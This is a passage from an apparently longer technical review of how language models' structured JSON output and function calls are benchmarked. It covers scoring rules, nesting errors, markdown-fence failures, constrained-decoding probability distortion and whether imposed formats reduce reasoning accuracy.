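Schema compliance was nearly perfect for most models on the Wikipedia passages, with a median of 97.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 99.97% but got the whole object right less than half the time. Compliance varied more on the meeting transcripts, from 54% to 99%. Qwen3-30B was one of the two most compliant models there, but its value accuracy was only 19.7%.

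The published value accuracy is stricter than the formula above. A response that breaks the schema scores zero, however many of its values are right. A response to a Wikipedia passage also scores zero if its structural F1 is below 0.95. Under that rule, the delivery record, with a structural F1 of 0.83, would score zero instead of 67%. For documents and meetings, the researchers multiply the score by (structural F1/0.90)² if the structural F1 is below 0.90, which would give the delivery record 57%.

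Responses that fail the schema score zero, so part of the difference between models comes from format failures. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest value accuracy on the Wikipedia passages, 69.3%, but only 85.8% of its responses satisfied the schema. Among those responses, its value accuracy was about 81% (69.3/85.8), close to GPT-5.4's 82.5%. The cases where it failed the schema may have been harder, so fixing the format might not raise its score that far.

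Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In one question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, the expected record lists one of them as "American". A model that writes "United States" gets no credit for that field. Its token F1 is also zero, because the two answers share no words.

Partial credit can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35". The four-word reference and the three-word answer share two words, so token F1 is 2 × 2/7, or 0.57. In another meeting, a model wrote "First of December" for "December 1st", which is correct but has a token F1 of only 0.40.

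Singh and colleagues give examples of both real errors and harmless rewordings, but they don't estimate how common each is. The problem is probably worst for meetings, where many fields hold short descriptions that people could phrase in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average token F1 on meetings was 46.4%, about twice its value accuracy. Its value accuracy therefore doesn't show that 76% of the details it extracted from meetings were false, although the low token F1 suggests that many were.

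The researchers also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it and used the lowest setting for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and a distilled DeepSeek model. They argue that extraction mostly involves finding and copying information already in the text. That seems less convincing for questions that combine facts from several passages, or for a meeting with hundreds of remarks. The scores are a fair guide to cheap, fast extraction but may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

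The researchers wrote the schemas and chose the scoring rules, and their company also has a model in the ranking, though that model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall and fifth on the Wikipedia passages. By July 2026, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* had 29 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning can't be fully switched off, had raised the best score on Wikipedia passages to 84.5%, but the best scores for documents and meetings had not changed. The list predates the leading models of late 2026.

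### Right values in the wrong places

When a model puts a value in the wrong field, it may have misread the source, or it may have read it correctly and made the error while writing the JSON. Zhang and colleagues isolated the second problem with a test called JSONPlacement. The model gets a shuffled list of 48 complete records and has to regroup them into nested JSON. Each record includes the identifiers that determine where it belongs, such as a school, a class and a student number. The task requires no interpretation, so a simple program could do it perfectly.

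The identifiers can repeat (two schools may both have a class called c2), so the model has to track the whole path. The table shows results for five of the six open-weight models on the main structure, which has five levels of grouping.

| Model | Values preserved | Values in the right place | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.2% | 53.4% | 1 of 24 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95.8% | 66.5% | 0 of 24 |
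| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.6% | 83.5% | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 20 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 23 of 24 |

A test that checked only whether the expected values were present would give Gemma 4 12B an almost perfect score, even though the model put nearly half of them in the wrong place. The larger models did far better on this structure, but on another five-level structure with different branching, each got only 12 of 24 outputs fully correct.

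Zhang and colleagues found two types of error. In a record-assignment error, the model puts a record in a place that exists but belongs to another group, such as listing a Class 1 student under Class 2. In a hierarchy-realization error, the model gets the nesting wrong. For example, it may close a container too early, so that the next school appears beside the list of schools instead of inside it. Almost all of Gemma 4 12B's misplaced records were hierarchy-realization errors, with 497 records outside the intended structure and only 8 in another valid place.

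A schema can rule out some nesting errors, but it will accept a student placed under the wrong class. Comparing the fields within a record doesn't catch this error either, because records usually moved as a unit. In synthetic tests, the researchers could trace 80.8% of the misplaced values to a single destination, and 98.6% of those had moved with the rest of their record. A misplaced student's name and grade would still match, but any count of students per class would be wrong.

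The researchers then tried a remedy for each type of error. To reduce assignment errors, they sorted the input records into output order, so the model didn't have to gather each group from all over the list. To reduce nesting errors, they had the model write each record as a separate entry labelled with its full path, such as school s1, class c2, student p7, so it didn't have to keep several containers open at once. A program can build the nested version afterwards. They predicted the effects of both remedies before generating new test cases. The table shows how many of 48 outputs, across two structures, were fully correct.

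| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sorted input | 47 | 10 | 19 |
| Full paths | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Both | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Sorting nearly solved the task for Qwen3.5-9B, which mostly made assignment errors, but the other two models needed both sorting and full paths. Using both also produced perfect outputs on 48 tasks built from real protein data. Full paths alone don't always help, and in a test with up to 96 records they reduced Qwen3.5-27B's fully correct outputs from 60 to 53 out of 72.

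These remedies are easiest to apply when a program knows the grouping fields well enough to sort the records, but such a program can also build the nested JSON without a model. When a model has to work out from an email or a contract which group each item belongs to, nobody can sort the items in advance. Zhang and colleagues did not test that case, but they suggest extracting flat records first and sorting them before nesting, which at least separates extraction errors from grouping errors.

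### From single fields to whole documents

A high score per field can hide a low share of usable documents. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, had 22 open models and GPT-4o turn 995 workplace messages, such as sick-leave requests and support tickets, into JSON. The best open model, Gemma 3 27B, had a field-level score of 0.96 but a document-level score of only 0.52, and GPT-4o's scores were the same. The document score is

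(correct documents / all documents) × (1 − failed documents / all documents)

where a failed document is one with no usable JSON at all.

The two scores are compatible because errors add up across fields, as they do across repeated runs. With about six values per message and independent errors, 90% accuracy on each value would leave 53% of messages fully correct. The field-level score is higher than 90% partly because it gives credit for correct field names and for text that is nearly right.

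The way the researchers asked for JSON changed the kind of error more than the number of correct documents. When they added schema enforcement to a prompt that already described the schema, total failures across the models fell from 1,597 to 18, but fully correct documents fell slightly too, from 7,791 to 7,646. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values, which are harder for a program to detect than missing JSON.

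Long documents and large schemas cause more basic failures. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 35 PDF documents with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. All 42 attempts at financial filings, which had the 369-field schema, failed.

The overall result depends heavily on how one counts the invalid outputs:

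| Fields counted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All fields, with invalid outputs as zero | 4.6% |
| All fields except those in financial filings | 28.0% |
| Only fields in valid outputs | 72.9% |

The 4.6% reflects what a user would have received, but the filings account for 84% of the fields, so one schema largely determines the figure. The 72.9% leaves out failed attempts, which were probably harder. Some failures had little to do with the models' ability to extract data. In 31 cases the JSON had a stray comma before a closing bracket, which a parser that allows trailing commas would accept. In another 20, Anthropic's service rejected the PDF because it had more than 100 pages.

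Ferguson and colleagues handle differences in wording by giving each field its own matching rule. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount may be off by up to 0.1%, and an LLM judge decides whether two names or descriptions mean the same thing. Their method also separates omission, where the model leaves out a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it fills a field that should be empty.

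Singh and colleagues compare list items by position, so a model that skips the first of 100 items may get almost no credit for the other 99, because each is now one place too early. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to match the items regardless of order before comparing them. This is fairer for a list such as an author's publications, but it would miss a real error in the order of events. The matching model's mistakes also affect the score.

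Their results for sports competitions show that the choice of scoring unit matters too. Models produced valid JSON in 27 of 30 attempts, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The scoring marked down whole lists of athletes for structural differences, even when most of the individual values were right.

A separate benchmark with the same name has results for newer systems. According to LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* (July 2026), eight of 14 systems scored above 90% on documents of up to ten pages. On documents of more than 50 pages, the commercial models that LlamaIndex called directly returned less than 35% of the expected values. Most of what they returned was right, so precision alone would have made them look reliable. Coding agents, which can write programs to work through a document, did better. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% on these longer documents. LlamaIndex sells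 extraction software, and its own product came first with 94.4%.

Even an object with no errors doesn't show where its values came from. *ExtractBench* (2026) also tests whether systems can point to the words that support each value. Specialised extraction services scored 46.4% on this test, while the general models and coding agents returned no supporting text by default. In the follow-up, *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), the best coding agent scored 27.7% on very long single pages and the specialised services scored zero.

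Some benchmarks stop at structure. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 18 formats, from JSON to web pages and diagrams. For text formats, the score is

0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × share of required elements found

In a typical task, the model writes a record about a fictional article, and the scorer checks whether paths such as the first author's name exist, accepting any invented name. Most models scored above 90% on common formats such as JSON and much worse on rarer ones such as TOML. The best overall average was 76%, which the University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* presented as an accuracy of about 75%. But an output can earn 20% just for parsing, so the average doesn't show how often models make mistakes.

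### Correct JSON inside a markdown fence

Even when every value is right, a program may reject the response because of the text around the JSON. Language models often put code between markdown fences, which are lines of three backticks, the first usually labelled with the format's name. A chat window displays the fenced text as a box, but a strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick because fences aren't part of JSON.

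In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer 1,319 questions from GSM8K. A short prompt asked for a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the problems, but its usable accuracy was 0% because it put its JSON inside code fences. Gemma 2 9B did the same in every response, so its usable accuracy was also 0%, although it solved 88.4% of the problems.

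An automatic prompt optimiser from the researchers' own company, Alomana, then rewrote the prompt, adding an instruction to return JSON without fences or other text. GPT-4o's usable accuracy rose to 95.2%, so the wrapping had caused almost all of the loss.

The study also reports 0% usable accuracy for a "naive" prompt, even though the models solved up to 85% of the problems with it. That prompt contained only the problem and did not ask for JSON. Answering in ordinary prose was therefore not an error, and the 0% is not evidence of a formatting weakness.

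With the prompt that did ask for JSON, the model, the prompt and the parser all contributed to the failure:

- The model added characters that aren't part of a JSON object, although the prompt asked for a JSON object.
- The prompt didn't mention fences or explain that a program would read the response directly.
- The parser was right to reject invalid JSON, but the developer could have removed the fences first. The researchers' own backup parser recovered the answers, which is how they knew that 95.7% were correct.

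The main fault seems to be the mismatch between the developer's prompt and parser. The parser enforced a rule that the prompt didn't state, and GPT-4o followed the rule once the prompt included it. If a model still adds fences after being clearly told not to, the model is at fault.

Galeone and colleagues argue that nobody writing a prompt could predict this behaviour without first observing the model, but it was well known by then. Jiang and colleagues' 2025 prompt already forbids markdown fences and asks for special markers at the start and end of the output instead. Phi-3-mini still lost many points because it often wrote the end marker incorrectly.

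Using code to remove the Markdown fences around JSON is usually simple, but it can go wrong if the JSON contains a fenced block, such as in a field that stores documentation. Markdown uses the same mark to open and close a block, so a program may mistake an inner fence for the end, whereas JSON uses different brackets for opening and closing. In a test described in *LatentMD* (2026), JSON parsed every time for every model and nesting depth, while Python code with nested triple quotation marks often failed.

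A prompt can also cause errors inside the JSON. For the harder MATH problems, Galeone and colleagues' prompt suggested writing answers in LaTeX, where commands start with a backslash. JSON uses the backslash for its own codes, so \sqrt makes the whole object invalid unless the model doubles the backslash. Other commands are worse because they parse but corrupt the answer. For example, JSON reads the \t in \times as a tab, so the program receives a tab followed by "imes". (Galeone and colleagues describe \times as invalid, but \t is a standard JSON code.) When the optimiser changed the prompt to ask for plain text such as sqrt(5), Llama 3.1 8B's share of valid outputs rose from 47.4% to 77.9% and its usable accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%.

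An evaluator can separate these causes by scoring the same responses twice, first exactly as the model wrote them and then after a fixed, published clean-up, such as removing an outer fence. For GPT-4o, the two scores would have been 0% and about 96%. The first score predicts how often a strict program will accept the output, and the difference between the two shows how much of the loss a few lines of code would recover.

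## Forcing a format and its effect on reasoning

A developer whose program rejects fenced JSON can strip the fences from every response, but it is usually better to have the model produce the right format in the first place. The methods for doing this differ in what they require and how much they guarantee, and some people worry that they make models reason worse.

### Ways to get a format

The simplest way to get a particular format is to ask for it in the prompt, by describing the fields, including the schema or showing a few finished examples. This often isn't enough. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that six open-weight models produced the requested format only 55.7% of the time with prompting alone.

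A program can also check each response and try again if the check fails. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of passing, the average number of attempts is 1/p. A model that gets the format right 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts on average, and one that gets it right 10% of the time needs 10. If the program limits the number of attempts, some requests will still fail.

Another option is to let the model answer in ordinary prose, then use a second call to put the answer into the required format. A small specialized model can handle the second call. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to do this, and 98.2% of its outputs matched the schema, compared with 74.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, with an ordinary prompt. Because reformatting can change the answer itself, they also measured how closely the values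 matched the reference in meaning. The trained model scored 92.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%.

Many providers also offer settings that control the format during generation. JSON mode, the older kind, ensures that the output is valid JSON but doesn't check it against a schema. Newer structured-output settings take a schema from the developer and enforce it by constrained decoding.

### Constrained decoding step by step

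In constrained decoding, a program called an engine follows the text as the model writes it. Before each token, a parser in the engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 (renormalising):

q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and 0 if it is not

where p(v) is the model's own probability for v at that point, and Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens.

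Suppose a model is answering the earlier question about the train, and the schema requires an object with one whole-number field, distance_km. The table shows some longer strings as single tokens and omits improbable tokens.

| Step | Model's probabilities | Z | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | code fence 0.70, { 0.25, The 0.05 | 0.25 | { 1.00 |
| 2 | "distance_km": 0.90, "distance": 0.10 | 0.90 | "distance_km": 1.00 |
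| 3 | 42 0.54, "42" 0.40, 43 0.06 | 0.60 | 42 0.90, 43 0.10 |
| 4 | } 0.80, km 0.20 | 0.80 | } 1.00 |

Without masking, the chance of getting exactly {"distance_km": 42} is 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.54 × 0.80, or about 10%. With masking, it is 90%. The other 10% goes to 43, which the schema can't rule out because it is also a whole number. Retrying without masking would also work here, but only about 11% of responses would be valid, so it would take nine attempts on average.

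The method works with any model that writes one token at a time, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), but the engine needs access to the token probabilities. Developers who use a commercial service therefore usually have to rely on the provider's engine.

### Which rules an engine enforces

A schema can contain many kinds of rule, such as a minimum length for a list, a pattern for a postcode or a field that is required only if another field has a certain value. Engines don't support all of them. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. They define three kinds of coverage:

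- declared coverage: the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error
- empirical coverage: the share for which the output in the test satisfied the schema
- true coverage: the share for which the engine allows every output that the schema allows, and no others

Nobody can measure true coverage just by running an engine, because a schema can allow infinitely many outputs. Geng and colleagues instead calculate

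compliance rate = empirical coverage / declared coverage

which estimates how far a developer can trust an engine once it has accepted a schema. The table gives the results for a hard set of schemas from GitHub, with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
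| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of these schemas but was reliable on the few it accepted. Outlines often ran out of time because the test allowed only 40 seconds for generation. The engines handled simple schemas much better, and on a set taken from function calls, every engine had an empirical coverage of at least 86%.

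These figures describe the engines as they were in January 2025. They show only roughly what each engine enforces, because the researchers generated one output per schema. If an engine ignores a rule and the model happens to follow it anyway, the schema still counts as covered.

A second test used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has valid and invalid examples for 45 categories of features. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks a valid example and under-constrained if it lets an invalid one through. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. However, Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, while XGrammar did so in three. Developers find out when an engine rejects a schema, but they get no warning when it accepts the schema and ignores one of its rules, so a program should still validate the output.

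Enforcing a schema can save time. If only one continuation is possible, such as the rest of a field name, an engine can insert it without running the model. The Guidance engine more than halved the time per token this way, while llama.cpp and Outlines increased it to about double or more.

### What masking does to probabilities

Masking checks whether the text so far could still become valid, but not how likely the model is to complete it validly. Suppose a model can write three strings of two tokens each, and the format forbids the string AB.

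| String | Original probability | With masking | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| AB | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The first token is A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.10. The engine blocks neither, because both can begin a valid string. After an A, it blocks B, so all the probability of AB goes to AA, which ends up at 0.90, while BA stays at 0.10. Retrying instead discards whole invalid responses, so AA and BA keep their original proportions, with probabilities of 0.45/0.55 (about 0.82) and 0.10/0.55 (about 0.18).

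No allowed string loses probability either way. The probability of a complete string y under masking is

q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where p(y) is its original probability and the Zs are the values at each of its T tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so q(y) is never smaller than p(y).

Masking distorts the odds between allowed strings. AA was originally 4.5 times as likely as BA. Retrying preserves that ratio, but masking doubles it to nine. If BA is the right answer, masking produces it 10% of the time and retrying 18%. If AA is right, masking does better, with 90% against 82%.

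The distortion can also matter at temperature zero. Suppose the probabilities were 0.05 for AA, 0.55 for AB and 0.40 for BA, and the format forbade AB. The model would start with A (probability 0.60) and then have to write AA, although BA was eight times as likely. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model starts to write 89,000, the engine blocks the comma, and the model continues to 890000.

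*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for avoiding this distortion:

p(v | valid) = p(v) × h(after v) / h(before v)

where h is the chance that the model, left alone, will finish with a valid output. In the first example, h is 0.55 at the start and 0.50 after an A, so the corrected probability of A is 0.90 × 0.50/0.55, or 0.82, the same as with retries.

For a real model, calculating h would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates h with a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. This brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the undistorted ones than masking did, as measured by KL divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL*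 (2026) keeps the mask and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to do well under it.

Restoring the original odds makes answers more accurate only if those odds favoured the right answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether formats harm reasoning in practice.

### Whether scores fall under a format

Saying that requiring a format harms reasoning implies both that scores fall when a format is required and that they fall because the reasoning gets worse, not because a program can't read the answers. People who want to fix the problem with better decoding also assume that masking causes it. The evidence for each of these three claims is different.

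In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) popularized the claim that forcing a model to answer in a set format can weaken its reasoning. They tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and two puzzles. In Last Letter, the model has to join the last letters of four names, and in Shuffled Objects, it has to work out who ends up with what after a series of swaps. On these tasks, the models generally did best in ordinary prose and worst in JSON mode. On classification tasks, they did as well or better in JSON mode, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

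Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working through the problem. Enforcing a schema with the reasoning field first can prevent this. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.0% on Last Letter in JSON mode, 83.1% in prose and 86.1% when OpenAI's engine enforced a schema.

In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 reply from .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the words "must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, list the fields or describe any tool. Kurt wrote a clear JSON prompt and ran it with and without masking. Llama scored 73% on Last Letter without masking and 77% with it, while the original chart showed less than 10% for JSON mode.

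This is good evidence that poor prompts caused the very low JSON scores. It is much weaker evidence that masking helps, because the four-point gain is only six questions out of 150. Kurt's schema also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which helps the model a little with the puzzle itself.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the comparison after improving the prompts further. Kurt's conclusion held for Llama, but GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% on Shuffled Objects in prose and 89.8% with an enforced schema. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap, with scores of 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with the schema. Unequal prompts therefore explain much, but not all, of what Tam and colleagues found.

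### Unreadable answers or worse reasoning

The program that extracts the answers can also lower a score. Kurt rescored one set of Llama's recorded prose responses in three ways. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser in 57%, and a more flexible pattern in 61%. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

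Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable answers were not the main problem in their tests. This is convincing for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, because only 0.15% of its JSON responses were unreadable but it scored 38 points lower than in prose. It is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku on GSM8K. Adding a schema to the prompt cut that model's score from 87.0% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON responses were unreadable, which could account for most of the drop.

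Lee and colleagues tried to remove this problem by giving credit for a right answer even when the format was wrong. For MATH-500, they also replaced rule-based scoring with an LLM judge because the rules often missed correct answers in unfamiliar notation. That change alone reduced the average loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6. The remaining loss is better evidence that the models reached fewer right answers.

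### How much comes from the prompt

*The Format Tax*, published in April 2026, separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. The models answered questions from MATH-500, GPQA and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles) in free prose, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with the same prompt plus masking. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with separate sections for the reasoning and the answer.

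With a prompt that included both the format's grammar and examples, asking for the format cost the six open-weight models 3.9 points on average, and masking cost another 1.6. Averages over all versions of the prompt are similar:

| Condition | Right answers, in any format | Responses in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 61.5% | – |
| Format in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format in the prompt, plus masking | 55.7% | 92.2% |

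Lee and colleagues also tested each combination of model, task and format separately. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone, and only three showed it with masking alone. Better decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the loss on average.

In the table, masking lowers accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7% but raises the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%. If right answers are equally common in valid and invalid responses, the share of responses that are both right and valid rises from about 32% to about 51%. For anyone who needs usable output, that gain outweighs the 1.6-point loss in accuracy.

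The prompt may matter so much because it changes how the model reasons. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the prose responses to the same questions, and right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. Some of those changes must be due to chance, because the researchers took only one sample per question at temperature 1.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher on average when prompted to use a format, mostly because of gains on logic puzzles. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Prompting for a format therefore doesn't always lower scores, but four small commercial models are too few to show how often it does.

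GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case in which enforcement itself did serious harm. With XML masking, its MATH-500 score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. With JSON masking, it scored slightly higher than in prose. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output in JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

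### What the no-harm proof covers

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about masking in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026). They argue that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and they offer a proof.

The proof holds the prompt x and the reasoning trace R fixed and considers only the final answer. Let y* be the right answer, and suppose the format allows it. Then

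accuracy without masking = p(y* | x, R)

accuracy with masking = p(y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The second can't be lower than the first, for the reason given earlier. It is higher whenever the mask blocks a token that could have led the model away from y*.

The proof is correct, but it applies only if the model has finished reasoning before masking begins. In a common JSON set-up, the reasoning goes in its own field, so the engine is already masking while the model reasons, and the trace may differ from what the model would have written freely. In Lee and colleagues' XML format, for instance, the reasoning couldn't contain the characters < and >, so a model couldn't write x < 3 in its working.

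Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on accuracy is indeterminate if a constraint removes some good traces and some bad ones. They also tested a constraint that made the reasoning begin with "Let's think step by step". On the AIME 2026 competition problems, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

Masking can't lower usable accuracy if the score counts only responses in the required format and the engine allows every response the scorer accepts. The earlier inequality applies to whole responses, including the reasoning, so every correct response that the engine allows keeps at least its original probability. At temperature zero, the mask changes a response only when the model was about to break the format, and the unmasked response would have scored zero.

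Masking can, however, lower a score that accepts right answers in any format. Suppose AB in the earlier example is the right answer in the wrong format, BA is the right answer in the right format, and AA is wrong. Without masking, 55% of the model's responses are right, but only 10% are also in the right format. Masking lowers the first figure to 10% and leaves the second unchanged.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a similar effect in models of up to three billion parameters. On simple arithmetic, three of these models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 3.3% of responses were both right and usable. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of responses that were both right and usable to 5.3%, but lowered the share that were right to the same 5.3%.

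Another of Ray's results is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its responses satisfied the schema with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Masking alone could not have caused this if the engine allowed everything the schema allows. Either the two set-ups differed in some other way, such as the prompt, or the engine was stricter than the schema, perhaps because it required a particular field order.

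### What still divides the two 2026 papers

Lee's and Nguyen's groups both find that models often do worse when they reason inside a format than when they reason freely first, and both attribute most of the difference to the prompt. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned in prose before writing JSON, but only 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field. On a longer version of the puzzle, all the model's masked JSON responses were readable but only 2.4% were right, so unreadable answers can't explain the low score.

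Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues disagree about whether masking itself lowers scores. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B. In Lee and colleagues' tests, JSON masking increased the model's average loss on MATH-500 from 9.1 to 15.6 points, while in Nguyen and colleagues' tests it raised the model's GSM8K score from 56.7% to 90.9%.

The scoring rules explain much of this contrast. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for JSON in a markdown fence, or for prose followed by JSON when the prompt had asked for JSON alone. Masking raised the share of readable responses from 62.6% to 99.8%. About 91% of the readable responses were right in each condition, so the model apparently solved the problems about equally well with and without masking.

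The strict rule may also hide a loss. With the JSON prompt, Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 192 tokens on Last Letter without masking and 73 with it. Its score rose from 0% to 9.8% with masking, but it scored 65.2% when it could reason in prose first. Many of the longer, unmasked responses may have contained the right letters in a format that earned no credit. Lee and colleagues would have counted those answers as correct, so they might have recorded a drop in score instead.

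The constraints also differed. Nguyen and colleagues report separate results for enforcing only the format and for also enforcing facts about the answer, such as its length. When models reasoned in prose before writing JSON, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter with only the format enforced and 71.0% when the answer also had to be four letters long. In one example, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", and the length rule restored the missing letter. This gain depends on knowing something about the answer in advance. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints that fit the task help small models more than large ones.

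The remaining question is whether masking reduces accuracy when the prompt, model and scoring rule stay the same and the schema contains no hints about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results also can't confirm that newer commercial models no longer lose accuracy because of the prompt.

### Reasoning before formatting

Both groups' results support letting the model reason before it has to follow a format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering in prose and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted response in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The two-call method also often scored higher than free prose. A change of format alone can't explain that, so the second call may also have repaired unclear or incomplete answers.

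Turning on a model's extended reasoning mode also worked well on average. In this mode, the model writes its reasoning trace outside the required format, then writes the formatted response. The mode improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It didn't help with writing prose in LaTeX.

In January, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative to a second call. The model reasons in prose until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends a response, and the engine then starts masking. In the October tests, this usually added fewer than 15 tokens per response, whereas a second call nearly doubled the total. The method also meets the main condition of the no-harm proof, because the trace is complete before masking begins.

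## Function calls and code that must run

Some structured output is meant for a computer to run, such as a whole program or a function call, which names an action and supplies its arguments. An evaluator can run this output as well as read it. A good result can then mean that the output is well formed, that it runs, that it passes the tests, or that it does what the user asked.

Suppose a customer of the courier company wants to cancel delivery D17 and get a refund to her card. The test checks only that D17 ends up cancelled. A programmer wants a Python function leap(y) that returns whether a year is a leap year. The tests check that it returns False for 2023 and True for 2024. In the first three rows of the table, each example meets the claim in its own row but not the claim in the next row.

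| Claim | Function call | Body of leap(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | cancel_delivery(id="D71", refund="card"): there is no delivery D71, so the system returns an error | return y % four == 0: Python stops because "four" has no value |
| Runs | cancel_delivery(id="D18", refund="card"): this cancels someone else's delivery | return y % 4 != 0: this gives the opposite of the right answer for 2023 and 2024 |
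| Passes the tests | cancel_delivery(id="D17", refund="voucher"): the test doesn't check the refund | return y % 4 == 0: this is wrong for 1900, which wasn't a leap year |
| Does what was asked | cancel_delivery(id="D17", refund="card") | return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0) |

All four calls comply with the function's schema, so a format check can't distinguish them.

A program that passes its tests must be well formed and must have run, but a program can do what the user asked and still fail the tests. For example, if the user never specified a function name and the tests call is_leap, a correct function named leap will fail.

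Some scoring scales combine whether code runs and whether it is correct into one score. In the data science test by Ni and colleagues, code gets 2 points if it runs and solves the problem, 1 if it doesn't run directly, and 0 if there is no code. The scale has no score for code that runs but gives the wrong result, although a separate mark for the answer partly makes up for this.

### Comparing a call with a reference

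The least resource-intensive way to score a function call is to compare it with a reference call without running either. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known benchmark of this kind, from the University of California, Berkeley. A program parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares each part with the reference. The order of named arguments and the spacing don't matter, but types do, according to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026). A call with the number 3 therefore differs from one with the text "3".

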